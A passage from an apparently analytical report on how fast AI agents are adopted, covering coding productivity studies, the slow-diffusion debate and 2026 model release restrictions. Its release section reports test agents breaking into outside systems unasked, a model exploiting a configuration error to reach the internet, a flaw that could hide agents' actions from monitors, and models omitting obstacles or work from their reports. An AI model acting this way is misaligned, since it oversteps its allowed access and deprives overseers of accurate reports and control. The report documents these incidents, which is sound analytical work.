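If this formula held, a better coding model would hardly matter, while completing reviews and decisions 50% faster would help a company a great deal. The formula is a simplification, because agents could also take over some of the human work, which would change the elasticity. But it shows how a forecaster could predict coding capability correctly and still greatly overestimate how much software results.

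The number of releases is also an imperfect measure. A company may put more into each release, and the count wouldn't reflect fewer bugs or better security.

Evidence from inside companies is similar. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study of a company with a "2x mandate" for its developers, compared how many pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging) each developer made before and after adopting AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 2.1 times as many pull requests that added features and 2.6 times as many that fixed bugs.

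The faster growth in fixes could mean that AI-written code needs more repair, or that AI makes it easier to clear old faults nobody had time for. The study could not measure what any pull request achieved. AI also writes more regular titles than people do, which makes its fixes easier to recognise. But among pull requests with classifiable titles, those labelled as AI were still 8 percentage points more likely to be fixes. Developers who know that management wants twice the output may also split one change into two pull requests.

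An earlier estimate comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which used a trained program to detect AI-written code in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It attributed 29% of new Python functions in the United States to AI but estimated that output had risen by only 3.6%. If all those functions had been additional, output would have risen by about 40%, so most of them evidently replaced code that people would have written anyway.

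Anthropic's prospectus contains the most extreme activity figure so far. According to Mint, the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90% of contributions in September. Together, these figures imply that engineers wrote 4.5 times as much code by hand as before, which isn't credible. Probably the figures count different things, or a few engineers who run many agents raise the average. Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, but that increase also reflects prices, demand and the quality of the models, so it doesn't isolate what coding agents contributed either.

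### How long agents work alone

In Anthropic's usage logs for Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile for the length of uninterrupted work had risen to over 45 minutes by January 2026. The best model's 50% time horizon was then almost five hours, so agents seemed able to do much more alone than people let them do.

The gap shrinks once both figures are in the same units. The logs record how long the agent worked, whereas METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, 45 minutes of its time corresponds to a task of three hours and 45 minutes. On METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of success at that length is about 54%. If their tasks resembled METR's, the users behind these longest stretches were already trusting Claude with work it would fail almost half the time. They could take that risk because the tests would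 expose many of the failures. Nearly all other stretches were shorter, though, so Anthropic may still be right that most users could delegate more.

Code changes made by or with AI often receive no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular public projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Where there was discussion, agents wrote 72% of the comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that people had made together with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Projects approved such changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from occasional contributors than when they came from core members.

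A maintainer may read a change closely and merge it without commenting, so these figures overstate how often nobody checked, but they still suggest much lighter supervision than companies describe. All four companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found using agents for limited tasks required a person to at least verify the output, and one, in a safety-regulated industry, required two people to review code. Volunteers and regulated companies had access to similar tools, but mistakes have different consequences for them. A forecaster who treated public repositories as typical would overestimate how much autonomy employers grant.

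### What carries over to other work

Customer service, law and accounting are also mostly digital, so agents can at least read the material. They differ from programming, and from one another, in how easily someone can check the result and undo a mistake.

| Work | What a program can check | What it can't check | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Whether the code runs and passes its tests | Whether it does what the user needed | Usually easy before customers rely on it |
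| Customer service | Whether a refund follows the rules | Whether the customer was treated fairly | A refund is easy to add, an insult hard to take back |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether the argument is sound | Hard after a filing or a missed deadline |
| Accounting | Whether totals match and balance | Whether an unusual item is in the right category | Easy in a draft, harder after a payment |

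Differences within each job may matter more than those between jobs. An accounting agent has something close to a test of its work when it matches invoices with delivery records, but not when it judges whether a supplier's excuse is plausible. So forecasts for particular tasks are likely to be more accurate than a single adoption date for all of accounting.

Confidentiality is also a problem in law, as it was for some of the software companies interviewed. Those companies couldn't send confidential information outside, so they ran smaller models on their own machines and got weaker results. A law firm that does the same won't benefit from a new frontier model until it can run a comparable model on its own computers.

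Consumer agents can do most of an errand and still leave the irreversible step, payment, to a person. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that work without waiting for instructions. With the user's permission, they can sign in to websites and buy things, but Mediasat reports that the user confirms every payment.

Coding agents may change other departments even if those departments don't adopt agents. In the invoice example, the fixed accounting software failed because it had no step for a delivery on a second lorry. A programmer with a coding agent could add that step in an afternoon, and ordinary software would then settle many of those disputes. Canale and Soulis cite a press report on McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which almost one respondent in three worked for an organisation that had decided against buying software because it could build its own version with coding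 agents. Surveying finance departments about their own use of agents would not capture this effect.

If other occupations were starting to follow programming, software development's 90% share of tool downloads should fall while total downloads keep rising. Tools that act on the world, such as by sending a message or editing a record, rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the period of that analysis, but most of those actions may have been changes to code. To detect a similar shift in accounting or law, a forecaster would need this share for each field's tools alone.

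Company records would be even more informative if they were published. A finance department could report how many minutes a clerk spends checking each invoice the agent has settled, how often the clerk changes the result, and what share of payments goes out without approval. A forecaster can learn little about future use from a rising number of licences if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. But if checking time falls and the clerk rarely changes anything, the department has a reason to let payments below a small limit through unchecked, and the forecaster can watch whether it then raises that limit.

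## The case for slow diffusion: AI as normal technology

A finance department might raise its agent's payment limit only after a year of clean results, and a better model wouldn't shorten that wait. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect delays of this kind to hold back most uses of AI. They made the argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, and have developed it in several essays since.

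Narayanan and Kapoor count even transformative technologies such as electricity as "normal", and they expect AI to transform the economy eventually. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said this would take "decades, not months or years". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

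### The argument in four steps

1. AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications advance at different speeds.
2. Adoption is slow because organisations have to rearrange work, and because safety and liability hold back use where mistakes are costly.
3. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, took decades to change the economy for similar reasons.
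4. A jump in capability therefore tells a forecaster little about deployment over the next few years.

*AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that if a company announced it had built AGI, the announcement would have no implications for other businesses.

There is good evidence that AI capability and use can change independently. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. OpenAI closed this gap with one product update because it controlled how the model was chosen, but it doesn't control a customer's payment rules.

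"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that applications improve slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could test each improvement only as far as was safe. Likewise, an agent can't learn to pay invoices by making thousands of mistakes with real money. However, agents can now practise some office work in simulated companies, where mistakes do no harm, so this limit is probably weaker for an invoice agent than it was for cars.

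### What factories had to rebuild

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. For nearly 40 years afterwards, according to the economist Paul David, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of production. To do this, they had to redesign buildings and find new ways to control the flow of work. Workers gained autonomy, so factories also had to change how they hired and trained people. Industries had to discover the best arrangement by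 experiment.

A finance department that adds an agent but keeps its old procedures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. The agent writes letters faster, but a clerk still approves every payment. The department might gain more by agreeing with suppliers on shared order numbers, which would prevent most disputes.

This history is a good reason to doubt that agents will sharply raise productivity across the economy by 2028, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly people will adopt them. David's puzzle was that productivity lagged while people were already using electricity widely, so a forecaster can't treat his 40 years as the time finance departments will take to start using agents. Part of the delay also came from waiting for power stations, wiring and cheaper motors, whereas most offices already have the computers and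 networks that agents need. The essay's main precedents (electricity, computers and the internet) are also too few to show how much such delays vary.

### Safety and liability

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that safety concerns will keep diffusion slow for the most consequential decisions. Its authors had compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as judging the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old techniques, even though researchers had developed far more powerful ones.

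One of the essay's examples also supports the opposite conclusion. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports an independent check of the tool on 38,455 hospital stays. The tool scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a typical alert setting, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Hospitals across the United States had still adopted it, and safety concerns didn't slow them because they didn't know how poor the tool was.

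Liability probably slows adoption more, because it applies even when the buyer trusts the product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. Doctors who rely on a wrong answer risk a malpractice suit. But a clerk who lets an agent settle a €40 invoice dispute risks only €40, so liability can't explain slow adoption in most office work.

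### Ten steps at a time

The argument about organisations matters most for ordinary employers. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 case studies of agents in regular business use. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings and calls the study the first large-scale, systematic one of its kind. In 68% of cases, agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty and deliberately limited the agents' autonomy.

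Keeping an agent's runs short is a sensible precaution. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. To complete a hundred steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

This makes the ten-step limit ambiguous evidence for slow diffusion. If companies limit agents because the agents are unreliable, they could relax the limit quickly as models improve. Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, take this view. In December 2025, they gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them.

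Their examples suggest that a more capable model can partly make up for a company's untidy records. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the retailer's database listed as "VortexLabs". Several weaker models found nothing and replied that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd and searched by product name instead. With the weaker models, the retailer would have had to clean up its database before using the agent.

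Other obstacles lie outside the model. In interviews at 12 companies, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that agents lacked knowledge scattered across departments and familiarity with internal languages and protocols. One participant called comparing developers with agents unfair because "the agents do not have all the information". People still had to check the output, which became harder as agents produced more. Only one company regularly used agents that delegated subtasks across different phases of development, and it also had a single cloud platform and few old systems. One case can't show that these conditions led to the wider use of agents, but it is what we would expect if the slow-diffusion argument is right.

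Agents didn't need much autonomy to be useful. One company that restricted its agents to reviewing code said they had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

### Expected and realised gains

Lobentanzer's review compares what people expected from AI tools with what controlled studies later measured. Before METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, the experienced programmers taking part predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and economists predicted 39%. The tools actually slowed the programmers down. But expectations aren't always too high. In the earlier experiment on a single well-defined task, participants estimated a gain of about 35%, which was less than they actually gained.

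Microsoft advertised that DAX, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, saved an average of five minutes per visit. A study of 99 clinicians found that their documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes per patient to 4.5, while their time on records after hours rose. Saving five minutes would have eliminated nearly all of their documentation time, although Microsoft may have counted other work as well.

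The most informative study is a randomised trial of two note-writing tools, Nabla and DAX, with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX had no statistically significant effect. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, and about 15% of those given one never used it. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it cut note-taking time in those visits by roughly 30%. The hospital would then have missed about two thirds of the possible benefit because of low use. More doctors might have used the tool if its model had been better, since they didn't strongly agree that its notes were as good as their own.

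The review shows that buyers should discount promised savings and subtract the time people spend checking the output. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a tool that drafts notes doesn't pursue a goal over several steps, and Epic's sepsis tool only makes predictions.

### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

Generative AI spread faster than personal computers did. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. "AI as Normal Technology" responds that computers were expensive and that most people used AI infrequently, for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours in August 2024.

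That range is probably the early estimate that misled the LEAP panel. The economists' later draft suggests that people were using AI about twice as much as the essay assumed. The total was still small, and the essay is right that time in use is a better measure of adoption than the number of people who have tried a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, and two months is too short for people to change how they work. However, by autumn 2026 it had over 100 million paying users, too many for curiosity to explain. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, similarly objected that AI revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier product, but conceded that some customers pay for subscriptions they rarely use.

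Software also spreads without new factories. A developer can give every customer a better agent overnight, and a company that already processes invoices with an older version needs no new equipment. Each upgrade may still require new tests and training, but the company doesn't have to start again. New companies can avoid the old procedures by designing their operations around agents, as a distributor founded in 2027 could do with its finance department. Similarly, new factories built for electricity never needed the drive shafts used with steam power.

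Programming shows how quickly adoption can follow once agents are good enough. Andrej Karpathy predicted a "decade of the agent" in late 2025, but in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The change happened within about two months, so crossing a capability threshold can have sudden effects in at least one occupation.

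Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe programming as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, execution, but people still have to decide what to build and deliver something that works for its users. This fits the finding of Demirer and colleagues that agents raised coding activity far more than releases of finished software. But their argument is mainly about whether programmers will keep their jobs, and a forecaster who used it to predict how many would use agents would have guessed far too low.

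A narrower version of the slow-diffusion argument is consistent with this case: capability gains predict adoption well where the complementary tools and habits already exist, as tests and version histories did in programming, and poorly where organisations still have to create them. Diffusion would then be slower in the average firm than in software teams, which fits McKinsey's finding that few organisations were scaling agents in any given business function.

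### Could an agent deploy itself?

A sufficiently capable agent might create those missing tools itself. It could read the manuals for a company's old systems, write the connectors between them, correct the records and draft new procedures. Most of the delays in the slow-diffusion argument come from human work, much of it the kind that developers are trying to automate. If this is right, integration time depends on the agent's capability, and past technologies such as the dynamo are a poor guide because they could not help reorganize the workplaces that adopted them.

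The time this would save depends on which steps the agent can take over. The times below are invented for a finance department that settles 50 disputes a month.

| Stage | People do the work | A capable agent helps |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the order, delivery and payment records | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| Rewriting procedures and training clerks | 6 months | 3 months |
| Supervised trial on 300 disputes | 6 months | 6 months |
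| Approval by auditors and lawyers | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 24 months | 12.5 months |

The trial takes six months because the department needs about 300 disputes in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An agent that works a hundred times faster wouldn't shorten the trial, because suppliers wouldn't send disputes any faster. The department could instead test the agent on old disputes in a day, which would cut the total to about six and a half months. But the suppliers in those disputes were responding to the clerk, and they might bargain differently with an agent.

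Another obstacle is that the company has to give the agent access to the payment system before it has any evidence that the agent is trustworthy. The company could start with a copy of its records, but someone would still have to decide when to connect the real ones.

Agents have begun to show some of the required skills. Google said in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google neither released the code nor explained what counted as human help. They still accept that the case adds to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no supervision. The long prompt suggests that people still specified much of the system,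 and a company that wants an agent to redesign its finance department would also have to specify what it wants.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* considers a related possibility, that an AI with superhuman coding ability would have picked up general skills that let it advance quickly in other areas with little feedback. Neither possibility has been demonstrated at an ordinary company. Current adoption data can't test them, because people still do most of the integration for today's agents, and both sides would expect integration done by people to be slow. Supporters of the self-deploying agent therefore need to say in advance what it would be able to do. Otherwise they can attribute any delay to the agent not being capable enough yet.

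### What would distinguish the two views before 2029

Both sides can accept higher test scores, rising revenue and more pilot projects, and both can expect companies to stop approving every action an agent takes. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies that require such approval tend to rubber-stamp actions or lose out to less careful competitors, and they expect companies to rely more on audits, monitoring and automatic stops. If a finance director let an agent make small payments without approval and had a clerk check a sample each week, that would therefore not be evidence against their view.

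Neither side has published thresholds for the following measures, but these would be reasonable ones for the end of 2028:

| Measure | Favours slow diffusion | Favours faster diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American work hours that involve AI | About 14% or less | About a third or more |
| Time to put an agent to work in an established finance department | A year or more | A few weeks |
| Companies with incompatible old systems, compared with new companies | Years behind | Little difference |
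| AI developers' engineers needed per new business customer | As many as in 2026 | Far fewer |
| Agents outside software that run more than ten steps unaided | A minority | A large majority |

The work-hours figures are projected from the 5.7% of work hours measured as involving AI at the end of 2025. If the odds that an hour of work involves AI keep growing at the previous year's rate, the share will reach about 14%, or about a third if those odds double every year. This measure covers chatbots as well as agents, so a fast rise would not necessarily mean that agents are spreading fast.

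Comparing how quickly old and new companies adopt agents is the most direct test of whether agents can deploy themselves. If agents can do their own integration, a company with 30-year-old accounting software should be able to adopt them almost as quickly as a company founded last year. The number of engineers AI companies send to help customers deploy agents is another useful check. OpenAI sends Forward Deployed Engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and agents that could deploy themselves would make most of these engineers unnecessary.

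According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum discussion, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, resemble such an assistant. But the launch doesn't show how often they complete errands without help, and users still confirm every payment.

The hardest test for slow diffusion would come if AI automated AI research. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) causes a discontinuity. He and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case, although they believe obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. METR's findings at Anthropic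 make this possibility more relevant than it was in April 2025. If automated research arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, and established finance departments still need a year or more to put agents to work in 2028, the case for slow diffusion will be much stronger. Slow adoption through 2028 without automated research would leave this part of the dispute unresolved.

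## The 2026 release decisions: how the capability race shaped access

Employers can't begin the slow process of adopting an agent until a developer offers them a model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept some of their strongest models from most customers, and a US government order briefly took two off the market. Most customers waited only weeks, but some of the causes of these delays could grow stronger as models improve.

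### Mythos Preview becomes two products

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. In the system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. The main worry was cybersecurity. Anthropic said in the announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026) that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted to give software makers time to prepare.

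Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners with early access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Most companies therefore couldn't buy the record-setting model in May, when METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more.

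On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the updated version for vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected Fable to pass on some harmless requests too at first. An accountant would rarely notice, but a company that tests banks' cyber defences would get the weaker model for much of its work.

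Three days later, Anthropic shut down both models for all customers. The American government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Officials feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In late June they let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls on Fable. A company whose invoice agent ran on Fable would have had to switch models or have clerks process the invoices for about 18 days.

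Anthropic has since agreed to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release. This adds a step to each launch, though it may make sudden withdrawals less likely. More than seven months after the first announcement, only vetted security teams and life scientists can buy the latest Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Other customers get Fable 5.2, which again is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

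### OpenAI releases one Astra and withholds the next

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety policy. The company expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the rating means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

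OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity features. Fortune (2026) reports that this group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It also reports that a wider pause in OpenAI's work had already delayed the release by some weeks.

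By the end of September, OpenAI was selling a model with its highest risk rating, so a forecaster who ruled that out in August would have been wrong. The rating affected which features customers got and how closely OpenAI monitored them, but ordinary businesses could still use the model.

OpenAI withheld its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In late September it cancelled the October launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These faults matter to employers because an agent asked only to check an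 invoice might pay it and leave the payment out of its report.

Customers could still buy GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra. Anyone counting OpenAI's releases that autumn would have seen steady progress, even though its strongest model on sale stayed the same.

On 17 November, after the cancelled October launch, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that several groups of paying users got it the same day. But according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault, so the release doesn't show that the company had solved the problem.

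Google similarly limited Gemini 4 Carbon to some cyber defenders at first, then opened it to everyone two weeks later, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Each wait in the table runs from the first restricted access to general release.

| Model | First restricted access | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | planned for the following days | days |
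| Gemini 4 Carbon | late October | 10 November | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | none announced | 17 November | none |

The later waits are shorter, perhaps because developers could reuse safeguards they had already built. But four launches are too few to establish a trend, and the table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached customers. It also leaves out the time between the end of training and the announcement, so the gap between a capability and its release can be longer than the waits shown.

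### The incidents and the pauses

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic also reported incidents in which test versions of its models, again without being asked, gained access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It used the time to harden its research environments and expand monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

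That pause has ended too. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and setting teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks an outside forecaster could easily have assumed the pause was still in force.

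The pauses took weeks, and the added monitoring continues to use computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer would complete about 17% less monitored work. If its computing power grew fourfold to sixfold a year, as it has for training frontier models, a developer would make up for a 20% overhead in five to seven weeks. The investigation used comparatively little computing power. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most about 0.15% of OpenAI's revenue that quarter.

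Another pause is quite possible. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disclosed several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

### Did companies trust agents less?

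Two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that customers became more cautious over the same summer. VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change live software after automated tests, without human review. Among organisations that used autonomous agents, the share that allowed some such changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

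*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports 140 respondents for August, 16% of whom didn't use autonomous agents. The 56% is therefore based on about 118 people and has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The drop from July was 19 points, and if July's sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 12.

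A bigger problem is that different people answered each time. Both groups were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases. That difference alone doesn't explain the drop, because the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. But the groups seem to have differed in other ways too. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and companies are unlikely to have nearly doubled their use of one supplier's tools in a month. Some of the apparent loss of trust may therefore come from the change in who answered.

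The 56% figure also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, usually for agents or changes they considered low-risk, and another 24% were building towards it. Organisations can quickly change such plans after bad press, even if the agents themselves work as before.

VentureBeat didn't establish why respondents became more cautious. The incidents are one possible cause, and respondents' own bad experiences may be another. Among organisations that test AI before deployment, 61% said that an agent or another language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

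If the drop is real, incidents affect how much autonomy customers give AI more than they affect adoption. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue kept growing quickly that quarter, so customers were evidently buying more AI even if they were more careful about letting it act unchecked.

### How long a restriction can last

A developer can restrict only its own models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months.

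At an average lag of four months, an open-weight model with general ability similar to that of Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, would be due in early August 2026. One similar to Fable 5 would be due in early October, counting from Fable 5's release, and one similar to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would be due in January 2027. These dates are projections, so they aren't evidence that such models appeared on time.

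By the first count, Anthropic used up about half of its four-month lead before the public could buy any version of the model. Waiting loses a developer sales when a free alternative is that close, which is one way the race pushes developers to release models even when they would rather test them for longer.

Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". OpenAI also thinks frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay concentrated. If they are right, restricting access mainly gives software makers a few months to fix their systems before attackers have similar tools.

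The lag for useful agents may be longer than four months. Epoch's estimate is about general capability, but an invoice agent also needs training on long tasks and good software around the model. Some open-weight developers may also depend on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Restricting access to the original model would then delay their models too, because they couldn't collect its answers. Developers are also making it harder to distill the models they do release. Fable 5 diverts some requests that look like distillation, and OpenAI strengthened its protections with GPT-6.2.

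For some employers, however, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier hardly matters. Once an open-weight model can handle a company's invoice disputes, the company can run it on its own computers and keep its records private, and the model's developer can't switch it off remotely. The company only needs an open-weight model that is good enough for the job, which may arrive long before one that matches the frontier.

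### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks and scarce chips

Prices for the strongest models fell quickly in 2026. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68% less. GPT-6.2 Astra also costs $8 and $40, which is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

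A lower token price doesn't necessarily make an agent's work cheaper, because agents use more tokens as their tasks get longer. Suppose an invoice agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step and rereads the whole record before the next one. Over n steps, it reads

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. That is 55,000 tokens for ten steps and about five million for a hundred. Developers give a large discount on cached input, text that the model has recently processed. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for it is $0.40 per million tokens, down from $1 for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the reading cost of one dispute, assuming that the agent pays the full rate for new text and the cached rate for the rest.

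| Length of the run | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| 100 steps | $5.95 | $2.78 |

The newer model halves the cost of a hundred-step run, but a company that moves from ten-step runs on the old model to hundred-step runs on the new one pays about 19 times as much per dispute. That could still be worth the money if the longer run saves a clerk an hour. A forecaster who expects falling prices alone to make agents affordable may be ignoring what companies will ask the agents to do.

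Better models can also finish the same task with fewer tokens. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Price cuts can't explain all of that saving, because even the largest cut, on cached input, left the price at 40% of the old one. If OpenAI's comparison is fair, the new model must also have used fewer tokens.

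Chips and electricity also limit access. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, such a run needs more than 150 megawatts throughout. Chips used for training can't serve customers at the same time, so a race to train larger models leaves less hardware for deployment. A developer that runs short can raise prices, tighten subscription limits or keep its most expensive model in-house. A more efficient model eases the shortage because the same hardware can handle more requests.

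### Proposals to slow down

Competition has also weakened one company's commitment to pause AI development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, under the new policy Anthropic no longer expects to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

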